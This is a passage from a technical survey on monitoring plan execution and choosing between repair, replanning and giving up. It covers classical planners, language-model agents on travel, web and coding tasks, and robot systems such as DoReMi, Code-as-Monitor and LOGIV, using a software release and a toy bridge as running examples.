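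Their method needs a planner that supplies the causal structure. Levine's executive, Pike, extracts the causal links itself, so it can monitor plans from any planner that uses the same kind of action descriptions. It also accepts plans with flexible timing, in which an action might start at any point within ten minutes and take between 5 and 20 seconds. In such a plan, the last producer of a condition may be unknown until the plan runs. For example, if the release makes two backups at the same time at different sites, and either one satisfies "backup", nobody can know in advance which will finish last.

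Before the run, Pike uses the time limits to work out which actions must finish before others start. For each precondition, it collects candidate links, one from each action that could be the last to supply the condition. During the run, it removes each candidate when its producer finishes. When it removes the last candidate, it activates that link and checks the condition until the consumer starts. If somebody deletes the first backup while the second is still being made, Pike raises no alarm, because the second will supply the condition.

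Reece and Tate's monitors also wait for the last supplier, but Levine proves that this rule gives the right answer: some schedule can still complete the plan if and only if every active link has held. The proof assumes that the observations are correct and that the remaining actions will work as the model predicts. It doesn't cover a second disturbance, which could undo the first.

Levine tested Pike in a simulated blocks world with random plans of five actions. The simulator made one fact false at a random moment, and the test recorded how long Pike took to report a failure, if it reported one. Over 1,571 trials the delay was typically 20 to 60 milliseconds. The simulator gave Pike the state of the world directly, so the delay excludes the time a camera would need to detect a fallen block. The test did not compare success rates with and without monitoring. Preparing a plan of around 150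 actions took up to about a minute, and the time grew roughly with the cube of the plan's length.

Ferrando and Cardoso (2022), in *RVPLAN*, generate precondition checks instead. Their tool uses runtime verification, a technique that compares the events in a running system with a formal rule. RVPlan writes the rules in past-time temporal logic, which can express statements about what has happened so far. For the deployment in the release plan, the part of the rule that concerns "tested" is

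$$\mathrm{H}\big(\text{deploy} \rightarrow \ominus\,(\neg\,\text{tested}^{-}\ \mathrm{S}\ \text{tested}^{+})\big).$$

Here tested⁺ is an observation that "tested" is true, and tested⁻ is an observation that it is false. H means "at every point so far", ⊖ means "in the previous step" and S means "since". The formula requires that before any deployment, "tested" was observed to be true and has not been observed to be false since. A condition therefore counts as true until an observation contradicts it. If no program reports the colleague's edit, RVPlan accepts the deployment. Even if a program does report it, RVPlan, like any precondition check, reacts only when the deployment is due. To prevent the deployment, the executor must also send the event to the monitor before carrying out the action.

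RVPlan can build one monitor for a particular plan or a general monitor for all the actions in the planning model. Translating the model into formulas took less than a tenth of a second either way. The plan-specific monitor was quicker to build for plans of up to about 70 actions. The general monitor took the same time to build for any plan length, processed events faster and doesn't need rebuilding when the plan changes. Ferrando and Cardoso suggest using the plan-specific monitor while the general one is being built. They measured only computing time, not how many failures the monitors would catch. RVPlan does not check effects, because a rule about an effect has to specify how long the monitor should wait for it.

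### What a check is worth

Boutilier (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, asks whether a check earns back its cost. In his example, a traveller plans to go from A through B to C, but the road from B to C may close. A check at B helps if the traveller would otherwise drive into the closure and have to recover from there. Its expected value is

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(B) = \Pr(B)\,\big(v(\pi_B) - v(\pi_{\mathrm{fail}})\big),$$

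where Pr(B) is the probability that the road has closed by then, $v(\pi_B)$ is the value of the best detour from B, and $v(\pi_{\mathrm{fail}})$ is the value of the trip if the traveller discovers the closure by running into it. The check is worthwhile if this expected value exceeds its cost.

As a simplification, suppose that a check uses 1 unit of resources, is always right and prevents a loss of 100 units whenever the condition has failed. The check is then worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 1%. At 5% it saves 5 units on average, but at 0.5% it saves only half a unit, which is less than it uses. By the same reasoning, comparing two fingerprints of the code is worthwhile even when edits are rare, but rerunning an hour of tests before every action probably isn't.

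The simplification leaves out the choice of when to check. Checking at A may be pointless if the traveller will check at B anyway and the detour from B is nearly as good. Checks can also be wrong. Boutilier therefore treats monitoring as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. The executor keeps a probability for each possible state, updates them after each observation and chooses the action with the highest expected value. At every step, it decides which preconditions to check, and then whether to continue or switch to the best alternative plan.

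To decide when to check a precondition using Boutilier's method, the executor has to know how likely each precondition is to fail or recover, how much each check reduces the plan's value, and how often the check is wrong. It also has to know the value of the best alternative plan at each step and the value of attempting an action whose precondition has failed. Boutilier assumes that preconditions fail independently, that actions have predictable effects, and that an alternative plan, once chosen, runs without difficulty. He gives each action a single precondition to keep the presentation simple.

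Each precondition either holds or doesn't, can be checked or skipped, and gives one of two answers when checked. With n preconditions, there are therefore $2^n$ states, up to $2^n$ combinations of checks, and up to $2^n$ combinations of answers. An exact solution for one three-step plan took 2.7 hours on a 550 MHz computer, and Boutilier stopped trying to solve another three-step problem after 21 hours.

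His approximation solves a separate problem for each precondition, as if no other could fail, and combines the answers during execution. The simpler version makes every check that any of the solutions calls for, and abandons the plan if any of them calls for that. This version can underestimate the combined risk. If ten independent conditions each have a 5% chance of having failed, the chance that at least one has failed is about 40%, though no single condition may justify abandoning the plan. To account for later failures, the second version works backwards from the last action and lowers the expected value of continuing. It chooses the same checks as the first but makes a better decision about whether to continue.

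The approximation took less than 6 seconds on the problem that had taken 2.7 hours, and about 4 hours on a plan of 400 steps. Boutilier compared the results with the optimum for 1,331 combinations of starting probabilities. The simpler version lost 4.9% of the value on average and 16.6% at worst, against 4.7% and 14.2% for the adjusted version. This comparison was possible on only one three-step problem, so the loss on long plans is unknown. On a five-step problem, where no optimum was available, the adjustment improved results by nearly 11% on average when conditions were between 80% and 90% likely to hold.

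The three-step problem also shows that checks may seldom be needed. Each precondition has a 1% chance of failing per step, so a condition that certainly holds at the start has about a 2% chance of having failed before step 3. Discovering the failure at that point raises the outcome from 2 to 4, an expected gain of 0.04. Checking one step earlier could raise the outcome from 2 to 8, but the chance of failure is only 1%, so the expected gain is 0.06. A check subtracts 0.7 from the outcome, so by the simple formula an executor that starts out certain should not check at all.

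Boutilier suggests concentrating on critical points, after which the plan becomes much harder to abandon. In the release, the migration is such a point. Checking "tested" once, immediately before the migration, would give most of the benefit of continuous monitoring. This is a good compromise when a plan has few steps that are hard to undo, although the code could still change during the migration.

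### When the observation is wrong

A false alarm interrupts a plan that would have worked. This may cause only a short delay, but a needless repair can also do damage, for example by replacing a good backup. If the check misses a change, the result is as bad as having no check, and the resources spent on checking are wasted.

The earlier calculation changes considerably if the check is unreliable. With the same 5% chance of failure, cost of 1 and loss of 100, a check that misses 10% of real failures saves 4.5 on average. If it also raises an alarm in 20% of the cases where nothing is wrong, and each false alarm causes a loss of 10, false alarms take away 1.9 on average. After subtracting the cost of the check, the executor still has a net gain of 1.6. If each false alarm causes a loss of 20, the executor loses 0.3 on average and would do better without the check.

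Only about 19% of the alarms in this example are real, because failures are rare. If a second check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the probability of a real failure rises to about 52%, provided the two checks' errors are independent. Rereading the same faulty sensor therefore doesn't help. Konečný and colleagues point out that a conflict with their timing rules may also come from perception. If a robot has started to drive but its sensors still report it as stationary, something may be blocking it, or the sensors may be slow.

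An executor can estimate the probability of still reaching the goal instead of treating each fact as true or false. In *Robust Plan Execution with Unexpected Observations* (2020), Lima, Cashmore and colleagues start with a plan and remove the ordering constraints that exist only because one action supplies a condition for another. During execution, a program searches for every order of the remaining actions that can reach the goal from the current state, including orders that skip actions. It multiplies the preconditions' probabilities along each order and uses the results to choose the next action.

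Suppose a colleague says before the release starts that the code has already passed its tests, and the executor assigns this a probability of 0.9. Skipping the tests (a1) leaves the success probability at 0.9, while running them raises it to 1 if the model treats actions as certain to work, so the executor runs them.

Lima and colleagues found in simulation that their method led to fewer replans and fewer actions. The number of possible action orders can grow factorially with the length of the plan, though constraints between actions usually rule out many of them. The probabilities are also approximate, because the calculation treats facts as independent and counts an uncertain fact again for each action that needs it. This can make the estimate too pessimistic for plans that use one fact repeatedly. If three actions rely on the same fact with probability 0.9, the calculation gives 0.73,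 but the chance that the fact is true for all three is still 0.9 if nothing changes it.

### Changes that make a better plan possible

A monitor that follows only the conditions a plan needs will miss changes that would allow a better plan. As Levine describes it, *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, by Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), addresses this by recording why the planner made its choices. During planning, the planner creates monitors for the plan's conditions and for the facts that led it to reject alternatives. Suppose the release planner rejected a method that leaves the live database alone because the method needs spare servers and none were free. A monitor would watch for free servers. If some became available, the planner could reconsider the method, but it would still have to work out whether the method is now better. Fritz and McIlraith's monitor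 for optimal plans recalculates the costs directly, but it needs a planner that finds optimal plans.

Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, look for opportunities within the current plan. Each causal link carries a fact that some action will produce. If the fact becomes true earlier for another reason, the action may be unnecessary. The program removes the link for that fact and drops the action if it supplies no other links. It then removes the links that supplied the dropped action and continues backwards through the plan.

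In one example, a robot plans to go to one room, prepare and grasp an object, then go to a second room and do the same with another object. After the first move, somebody hands it the second object. The robot no longer needs to grasp that object, so it doesn't need to prepare it or go to the second room either. Without calling the planner, the program reduced the five remaining actions to two: preparing and grasping the first object.

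Borrajo and Veloso compared this method with replanning after every difference between the expected and observed states. They used simulated tasks in which a robot collected objects, questioned people or cut ingredients. Replanning took up to a hundred times as much computation, and it ran out of time on the largest questioning task in two of the three settings. However, it sometimes found slightly shorter plans. In the largest object-collecting task with few opportunities, it needed 103 actions and the new method needed 110. The comparison favours the new method because the robot perceived five new objects, people or ingredients after every action, which forced the other system to replan each time. A system that first checked whether the change mattered, as the Shakey group's did, would have been a stronger competitor.

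The published procedure also stops checking one condition too early. When the robot receives the second object, the program deletes the link between holding it and the goal. This removes the condition from the list of things to sense, although the goal still depends on it. If somebody takes the object back, the robot may not find out until the end. IPEM's treatment of links would avoid this by keeping the link and making the present state its producer, so the robot would keep checking the condition until the goal no longer depended on it.

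## What should happen when a check fails: repair, replanning or giving up?

When a check fails, the executor can repair the plan, replan or give up. Repair changes the broken part and keeps the rest. Replanning discards the remaining actions and looks for a new plan from the current state. Giving up means leaving the goal unmet and usually handing the task to a person. The best choice depends on how much of the plan the failure affects, who else relies on the plan, and what the executed actions have already changed.

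### Repairing the release plan

After the colleague's edit, the release's state is {backup}. The executor keeps a3 and a4, which need {backup, tested} according to the earlier regression. Since a1 adds tested, has no preconditions and deletes nothing, the executor puts it before a3. Regressing through a1 then leaves only {backup} as a requirement, which already holds. The repaired plan is a1, a3, a4, and it doesn't repeat the backup.

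Most repairs are more complicated, because an inserted action can have preconditions that need further actions, and it can delete something the kept actions rely on. If the tests wiped the disk that holds the backup, inserting a1 would restore "tested" but destroy "backup". Repair is therefore still planning, with part of the plan fixed in advance.

A planner that started afresh from {backup} would find the same three actions, possibly with the migration before the tests. The two methods give different results when the task has several solutions. If spare servers have become free, for example, a new plan might use them and leave the live database alone, and it might well be better. But the repaired plan keeps the Saturday downtime, which support staff have already announced to customers and during which another team has scheduled its own maintenance.

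### Is repair less work than planning again?

Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that repairing an old plan is not guaranteed to take less work than making a new one. They took STRIPS-style actions and asked whether some plan solves a new problem while keeping at least k actions of an old plan. Answering this is PSPACE-complete in general, and so is deciding whether any plan exists. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and every known method needs exponential time on some instances.

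The result holds even if the old and new problems differ by a single fact in the goal or the initial state, as they do when "tested" is lost. For goals, this is because a planner could plan from scratch by making a series of such small modifications. It could start with an empty plan, which achieves an empty goal, then add the facts of the real goal one at a time and modify the plan after each addition. If each modification were easy, planning from scratch would be easy too.

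Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can be harder than planning from scratch, because the planner must also choose which old actions to keep. Nebel and Koehler found a class of problems in which a program can quickly decide whether a plan exists, but deciding whether a plan can keep k of the old actions is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast general method for it.

In experiments, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared replanning with a repair method built on LPG, a planner that searches by making local changes to a plan. Repair produced more stable plans, meaning plans more similar to the original, and produced them faster. They argued that this stability is valuable in itself. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, quotes some of their figures. In a transport domain with drivers and trucks, repair changed 8.9% of the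 actions in the original plan's first step, while replanning changed 66.0%. As little as 15 to 20% of an original plan survived replanning, and the advantage of repair grew with problem size.

The theorems and the experiments are compatible. A worst-case result means that some problems in the class are hard, but not that they are common. After a typical disturbance most of the old plan still works, so a search that starts from it begins close to a solution. Nebel and Koehler themselves expected reuse to be faster in some situations. Their result that modifying a plan can be harder than planning from scratch also applies to a planner that must keep as many old actions as possible, whereas a local search can keep fewer and stop at the first plan that works.

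Nebel and Koehler also distinguished two reasons for modifying a plan. One is to save computing time by reusing an old plan from a library, and a rule that protects old actions makes that harder. The other is to keep old actions after a failure during execution, which may be worth extra computing time because people have already acted on them. The Saturday announcement would be a reason to keep them even if a new plan took no time to compute.

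### How much damage is too much?

Tewari's paper, dated November 2026, turns the choice into a decision problem. The plan has n remaining actions, and one action depends on another if it uses an effect of the other, directly or through actions in between. When something breaks an action, every action that depends on it is in doubt as well. Tewari calls the broken actions and their dependents the validation footprint. The footprint's share of the plan is the depth of the damage, d. Repair, replanning and abandonment are then worth

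$$U_R = V - \Delta(d) - c_R(d) - \sigma\,\delta_R(d)\,n, \qquad U_P = V - c_P - \sigma\,\delta_P\,n, \qquad U_A = W.$$

Here V is the value of finishing with the best new plan, and Δ(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is. The terms $c_R(d)$ and $c_P$ are the penalties for computing a repair and a new plan. The repair changes $\delta_R(d)\,n$ actions and the new plan changes $\delta_P\,n$, with a penalty of σ for each change. W is the value of giving up.

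Tewari assumes that repairs take more effort, get worse and cause more disruption as the damage deepens, while a new plan always takes the same effort. The advantage of repair therefore shrinks steadily and reaches zero at no more than one depth. The executor should repair below that depth. Above it, the executor should replan, or give up if a new plan is worth less than W. This threshold follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the factors that move it are more interesting.

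Tewari's example is a plan of 30 actions with V = 40. A new plan costs 3 to compute and changes 24 actions. A repair costs $6d^{1.2}$, lowers the value of the result by $8d^{1.5}$ and changes $7.5d$ actions. If giving up is worth 30, the choices are as follows.

| Price per changed action | Value of a new plan | Repair up to a depth of | Beyond that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 32% | replan |
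| 0.25 | 31 | 65% | replan |
| 0.40 | 27.4 | 66% | give up |

σ, which Tewari calls the stability price, represents the trouble that each change causes other people and programs. Even a modest σ can justify keeping a worse plan. At a depth of 50%, the repaired plan is 2.4 units worse than a new one after accounting for computation, but it changes about 20 fewer actions, so a σ of 0.12 per change is enough to make up the difference.

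The penalty for changing a plan matters more as planning takes less effort. If a language model can write a new plan with almost no effort and the penalty is zero, the threshold for replanning falls towards zero and the executor should replan after every disturbance, unless shallow repairs also take almost no effort. Constant replanning may be best for the agent's own task, but it wastes the time of everyone who approved or relied on the old plan. Tewari concludes that designers should explicitly penalize an agent for each change. This is sensible, but somebody has to choose the penalty, and Tewari's model doesn't include a way to measure it.

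The shape of the plan matters too. In the release, a4 depends on a1, a3 depends on a2, and a4 depends on a3 and therefore also on a2. That makes four dependent pairs. If each action is equally likely to break, the expected footprint is

$$1 + \frac{R}{n} = 1 + \frac{4}{4} = 2 \text{ actions},$$

where R is the number of dependent pairs. Counting gives the same answer, because the footprints of a1, a2, a3 and a4 contain 2, 3, 2 and 1 actions. If each action depended on the one before, there would be six pairs and the expected footprint would be 2.5. The gap is wider in long plans. In a single chain of 30 actions, one break puts 15.5 actions in doubt on average, or 52% of the plan. In three separate chains of ten, the average is 5.5 actions, or 18%. With no price on changes, the average break in the single chain is past the 32% threshold, while the average break in the three chains is well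 short of it.

The footprint can overstate the damage. After the colleague's edit, a4 is broken and only a3 and a4 remain, so the depth is 50%, but one test run repairs the plan without changing either remaining action. Tewari acknowledges that the footprint is only an upper bound when another action can supply the lost effect. This will often be true after outside interference, because the original producer worked once and can usually run again.

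If disturbances keep coming and every revision has a fixed overhead, the best policy in the model is to tolerate small mismatches, even if that means keeping a plan the executor would not choose if it were starting afresh. Tewari also assumes that each repair makes the plan more awkward to run and change, and calls the accumulated burden patch debt. Once this debt outweighs the savings from repair, the best policy is to make a new plan. A release plan with five emergency insertions may well have reached that point. However, a good repair can also simplify a plan, in which case the assumption fails.

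The executor may not know the depth until it has examined the damage. Suppose that in the 30-action plan, with no penalty for changes, the depth is equally likely to be 10% or 60%. Replanning then has the higher expected value if the executor doesn't examine the damage first. An examination would let it repair in the 10% case and gain 2.4 units over replanning, so the examination is worth up to 1.2 units. If both possible depths were above 32%, the executor would replan either way and the examination would be worth nothing. Always replanning is therefore reasonable where damage is predictably deep and a new plan is worth more than giving up.

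These results come from a model, not from deployed agents. Tewari checked the propositions numerically in about 1.6 million evaluations, which supports the algebra but cannot show that real costs behave as the model assumes. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an AI-focused investment firm, and discloses a possible financial interest in the subject.

### Tests on language-model agents

The most direct comparison of repair and replanning uses travel plans. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with itineraries that meet all of a traveller's requirements, then makes flights, hotels or attractions unavailable. In 500 cases there was one such disruption. Of these, 375 could still be solved, and 125 could not because the traveller had insisted on a hotel that was no longer available. Another 200 cases, all solvable, had two or three disruptions at once.

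Yuan and colleagues compared three methods. In LLM-Z3, a language model extracts the requirements and a constraint solver builds a new itinerary, with no requirement that it resemble the old one. IPyHOPPER, one of the hierarchical methods in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), uses no language model. It arranges the old plan as tasks and subtasks, finds the action that fails, and replaces the smallest task containing it, moving up to a larger task if that doesn't work. In the third method, adapted from iTIMO, a language model edits the itinerary directly by adding, replacing or deleting items. The ranges in the table cover three language models.

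| | LLM-Z3 | IPyHOPPER | iTIMO adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, one disruption | 84.6–97.0% | 96.8% | 67.0–88.6% |
| Success, several disruptions | 84.0–93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0–75.5% |
| Average edits, one disruption | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Itinerary preserved, one disruption | 65% | 93% | 92–93% |
| Itinerary preserved, several disruptions | 57% | 87% | 86–87% |
| Average tokens, one disruption | 938–1,369 | 0 | 19,486–24,205 |

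On the 346 single disruptions that both IPyHOPPER and the best version of LLM-Z3 repaired, IPyHOPPER averaged 1.0 edits and LLM-Z3 averaged 6.8. Because the cases are the same, this large difference in stability does not come from one method succeeding on easier ones. It may result less from replanning itself than from the lack of any reward for preserving the itinerary. A solver that minimized changes would probably keep more of the itinerary, but its search would be harder.

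Success rates are closer. With one disruption, the best version of LLM-Z3 solved 485 cases and IPyHOPPER solved 484. With several disruptions, LLM-Z3 led by 186 to 178. Tewari treats this lead as a qualitative match for the threshold model, because a new plan does better when the damage is deeper. The match is weak, because IPyHOPPER ran into its five-minute limit in 12 of the 200 cases, more than the gap of eight, so the result could depend on the time allowed. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the groups of cases used different itineraries, and that the methods differed in their feedback, budgets and choice of candidates as well as in how much they revised.

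The token counts conflict with Tewari's assumption, in the threshold model, that light damage takes little effort to repair. The language model that edited the itinerary usually made a single change, yet it used 17 to 24 times as many tokens as the same model did in LLM-Z3. Tewari allows that the effort a language model needs for a repair may hardly depend on the damage, but in this test repair also took far more effort than replanning. For an agent like this one, the reason to repair would have to be stability.

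The 125 impossible cases tested whether the methods could give up. IPyHOPPER detected the conflict in all of them, LLM-Z3 with DeepSeek's model in 85, and the iTIMO adaptation with Qwen's model in only 60. DeepSeek's model repaired more solvable cases with LLM-Z3 than with iTIMO (338 against 318), but iTIMO came out ahead when correct refusals were also counted. However, all 125 cases involve the same kind of conflict, and detecting it is much easier than proving in general that no plan exists.

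The evidence for web agents covers a single round of replanning. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave small language models 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the home store. The model wrote a plan of subgoals and carried them out one by one. After each subgoal, a language model judged whether the page showed the intended result. If a subgoal kept failing, the agent decided whether the plan was worth saving, then either continued from the last subgoal that had worked or wrote a new plan.

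Aghzal and colleagues report that this one round of replanning substantially improved both subgoal completion and overall success, but the revised plans were less like those written by human experts. The plans that gpt-5-nano wrote in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, exactly matched 67.7% of the human steps before replanning and 59.0% afterwards. The share of human steps missing from the plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%.

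Similarity to an expert's original plan is probably a poor measure of recovery. For example, an agent that has already found the right shop doesn't need to search for it again, and one facing a broken menu needs a route the expert didn't consider. Some of the improvement in success may come from the extra attempts that a second round allows, rather than from the new plan. The success verdicts are also uncertain because a language model made them, although the researchers checked a sample by hand.

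Software agents often use a simpler form of repair, in which the model retries the failed step with the error message in view. In *Managing the Stochastic*, Thompson (2025) pairs each piece of generated code with a program that checks it. The workflow moves on only if the check passes; otherwise, the model receives feedback and tries again. Thompson tested this on three coding tasks with 13 small models. Among the models that could follow instructions reliably, success rose by up to 66 percentage points, using 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation as a single attempt.

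Retrying works when the mistake is in the latest step. Suppose a model writes tests and then code, and one of the tests checks for the wrong answer. Correct code will fail that test every time, because the mistake is in an earlier step. Thompson's published loop has no branch that returns to an earlier step, so it would use up its attempts and report failure. A causal link would help here because it leads from the failing step back to the one that produced the faulty test.

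### Effects that have already happened

When a check fails in Thompson's design or in the travel study, changing the plan is enough. If a piece of code is rejected, only the time spent writing it is lost, and Thompson's design stores each attempt as a separate version, so the next one starts from a known point. The travel study did not cover trips already under way.

The migration is different because it changes a database that customers use. If the colleague edits the code after the migration and the new code fails its tests, the release is half finished, in the state {backup, migrated}, and removing a3 from the plan doesn't help.

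A program can delete a failed step from a language-model agent's history, the record of calls and results that the model reads before its next step, and let the model continue from an earlier point. This may stop the model from repeating a bad line of reasoning, but it doesn't undo the step's outside effects. If the program deletes a database migration from the history, the model has no record of it and may migrate the database twice. The executor should therefore keep a separate record of outside effects or check the actual state again before it plans.

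To reverse an effect, the plan needs a compensating action. In the release, this could be restoring the old database from the backup. The action's preconditions are "backup" and "migrated", and it makes "migrated" false. Once the action is in the model, the planner can use it like any other. If the new version is already in service, the team has to take it offline before restoring the database, and restart the old version afterwards.

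Compensation seldom restores the exact earlier state. If customers placed 200 orders after the backup, restoring the backup deletes those orders unless another action saves them first. Some effects cannot be reversed. If an agent sends customers a wrong announcement, it can send a correction, but people have read the first message and may have acted on it.

The effects of executed steps also change the value of giving up. Before the migration, the team can abandon the release and keep a working service and an extra backup, but abandoning it afterwards may leave the service broken. In Tewari's example with a price of 0.40, the executor gives up once the damage exceeds 66%, because giving up is worth 30 and a new plan only 27.4. If an irreversible step lowers the value of giving up to 5, the executor should repair up to a depth of 79% and replan beyond it. If it is still going to stop, it should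 first adopt a new goal, such as having the old version running on the old database, and plan how to reach it.

### When to stop trying

Without a limit, a repair loop can run forever. Thompson sets a maximum number of attempts for each step and resets the count when the step succeeds. This limits the total number of attempts in Thompson's workflow, which only moves forward, but not in an executor that can return to earlier actions. Suppose the colleague edits the code every time the tests finish. The executor reruns a1, which succeeds, then finds that "tested" is false again and goes back to a1. No action ever fails, so the counter never reaches its limit. The executor needs a limit for the whole run, or a way to detect that the same link keeps breaking. Fixing the underlying problem here means stopping edits until the deployment is over.

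A fixed retry limit is easy to enforce but does not account for what the executor learns from each failure. Suppose a fault has an 80% chance of being temporary and a 20% chance of being permanent, and each attempt works half the time if the fault is temporary. The first attempt then has a 40% chance of success. Each failure makes a permanent fault more likely, so the chance falls to 33% after one failure, then to 25%, 17% and 10%. If each attempt uses up 1 unit of value and success is worth 8 units more than giving up, another try is worthwhile only while the chance is above 12.5%, so the executor should stop after four failures. If the first error message shows that the credentials have expired, the executor should not retry until it has new ones.

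Each retry also gives the final check another chance to accept a bad result, so a loop that runs until something passes may end with one. If a check wrongly accepts 10% of bad results, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten bad results is 65%. A longer loop therefore needs a stricter check, or a second check that the model did not see while revising its work.

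When the executor gives up, the person who takes over needs more than an error message. In the half-finished release, they need to know that the database has already changed, that the "tested" condition is missing, where the backup is, and which repairs the executor has already tried.

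## How are these checks used on robots driven by learned models?

Shakey's executor could compare the world with a plan written by STRIPS. Many robots now run a vision-language-action model (VLA) instead, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Such a network, called a policy, has no list of actions with preconditions and effects, so a monitor has no causal links to extract and nothing to regress. To use the earlier methods, designers add a separate program that keeps an explicit plan and gives the policy one action at a time.

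### Why a policy keeps no record of what it still needs

A VLA typically predicts a short series of movements, and the robot carries out some of them before the network predicts again from a new image. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainVLA*, point out that such policies replan at every query, so they only partly carry over knowledge of what earlier actions achieved. According to *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026), most policies keep any reasoning about a long task implicit in their hidden states, the numbers a network computes between input and output. A monitor can't directly read a condition, its producer and its consumer from those numbers.

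Suppose a robot is building a toy bridge, and someone knocks over a support after the robot has placed it correctly. The next image shows the fallen support. The policy may pick it up again if the scene resembles training examples in which the support still had to be placed. Or it may continue and lower the beam over a gap.

Training can make the better response more likely. In *From Reaction to Anticipation*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a policy on a simulated pouring task in which the cup moved after the robot had grasped the bottle. The policy succeeded in 26 of 50 trials. When they replaced half of its 40 extra training runs with runs that included recoveries, it succeeded in 39 of 50 trials. A policy can therefore learn to react to a lost condition without an explicit record of it, but this test used the same kind of failure that the new runs were meant to cover.

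*HELM* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy called OpenVLA completed 58.4% of a set of long simulated tasks, and that giving it a longer input history added only 5.4 percentage points. Success rose to 81.5% with the addition of a memory of key images, a network that predicts whether an action will fail, and a controller that can return to an earlier point. These figures don't separate the benefit of the checks from that of the memory.

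### Checks written by language models

Before LOGIV, several systems used a language model to choose among learned skills, such as picking up a red block, and gave it feedback about the result. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) provided this feedback after each step. One version reported whether the last action had succeeded, and another listed the subgoals achieved so far. With added noise, the robot stacked all the blocks in 10% of 50 trials with the first kind of feedback and 26% with the second.

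The difference makes sense because the robot can knock over an unfinished tower while working on something else. A report on the last action covers only that action, whereas the list of subgoals also shows which earlier results still hold. However, scripted modules supplied the feedback in this simulation, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works with ordinary cameras.

*DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added checks during each step. The language model writes a list of conditions for the step it has chosen, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks them every 0.2 seconds. In the stacking example, "the red block is on the brown block" stays on the list while the robot picks up the green block. This is close to monitoring a causal link throughout its protection interval. But the list doesn't record which later action needs the condition,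 and the check stops if the language model doesn't repeat the condition for the next step.

The early warning helped a simulated humanoid carry a box that it had a 4% chance of dropping each second. DoReMi succeeded in 94% of trials, compared with 46% for Inner Monologue. With perfect feedback at the end of each step, Inner Monologue succeeded in 96% of trials but took 61 seconds on average. DoReMi with a specially trained detector had the same success rate and took 37 seconds on average.

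Detection was harder in cluttered scenes. On a food-collecting task, the vision-language model gave 35 wrong answers out of 138. After training on 128 labelled images, it gave 7, and success under the strongest disturbance rose from 37% to 91%.

Frequent checks also give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 checks over ten seconds is about 40%. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) found that DoReMi sometimes falsely reported that a block had fallen off, and the robot then repeated a finished step. In a tea-pouring task without disturbances, the robot succeeded in 2 of 10 runs with no monitor and in none with DoReMi.

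Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write a short program for each subgoal. The program tracks points on the objects and calculates distances and angles, so it can stop the robot if, for example, a pan tilts by more than 15 degrees. In a stacking task with frequent drops, the robot succeeded 88% of the time with these programs, compared with 77% with DoReMi and 75% with Inner Monologue. The program can check that an earlier result still holds, such as the bread being in the pan, but only if GPT-4o lists it among the current subgoal's conditions.

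### How LOGIV checks a plan

*LOGIV* takes the conditions it monitors from a symbolic plan. People first describe the available actions, the objects, the initial state and the goal in the planning language PDDL. A planner then finds a sequence of actions, and a separate program, VAL, checks that every precondition holds and that the sequence reaches the goal. If the check fails, the planner looks for a different sequence.

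LOGIV then turns the plan into a graph. Its causal edges are the causal links described earlier. For example, one edge records that placing a support supplies a condition for laying the beam. Resource edges preserve the order of actions that need the same arm or gripper, or that would undo each other's conditions. At each step, the system finds the actions whose predecessors in the graph are complete and whose conditions hold, and runs the one that comes first in the original plan.

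The system carries out three checks, which it calls gates, before and after each action.

| Gate | Before the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| State | Do the images and robot sensors establish the relevant facts? | What is the new state? |
| Node | Do the action's preconditions hold? | Did the action have its expected effects? |
| Graph | Do the links and resource order permit the action? | Do the conditions needed by remaining actions and the goal still hold? |

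For the State Gate, GPT-4o extracts facts from the images, and the system combines them with readings from the robot. If a fact remains unclear, the robot takes up to three more observations, perhaps from another viewpoint. If these don't settle it, the gate returns "unresolved" and the run ends as a failure. This is cautious because a wrong guess could make the system miss a failure or attempt a needless repair.

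In the bridge example, something displaces a support while the robot is grasping the beam. The grasp succeeds, so the Node Gate passes. The Graph Gate then detects that the displaced support is still needed for laying the beam, and it triggers a repair. The support's original placement stays marked as complete because that action succeeded at the time.

By contrast, the verifier in *RDGen* (2026) checks whether an action had its intended effect and, if so, records it as completed. If the support falls later, that record doesn't change, so the robot recovers only if the planner detects the problem in a new image.

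LOGIV does not check during an action, so it detects the displaced support only after the grasp has finished. This delay may not matter for a short movement, but DoReMi's box experiment shows how much time a robot can lose by finishing a long movement before checking.

### Repairing the bridge

LOGIV begins a repair by selecting which unfinished actions to keep. It replaces an action that has just failed to produce its effects. If an action lacks a precondition, or if an earlier result has disappeared, LOGIV keeps the action that needs the missing condition and looks for a way to restore that condition. It uses regression through the kept actions to find the conditions that the repair must achieve.

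A simplified bridge with two supports shows the calculation. The robot still has to grasp the beam and lay it across the supports.

| Point in the retained plan | Facts that must hold |
|---|---|
| At the end | beam laid |
| Before laying the beam | both supports in place, beam in gripper |
| Before grasping the beam | both supports in place, gripper empty |

If a support moves before the grasp, the repair has to put the support back and leave the gripper empty, because the retained grasp action will then pick up the beam. If the support moves during the grasp, only laying the beam remains, so the repair has to end with both supports in place and the beam in the gripper. A second arm might restore the support while the first holds the beam. Otherwise, the robot has to put the beam down, restore the support and grasp the beam again.

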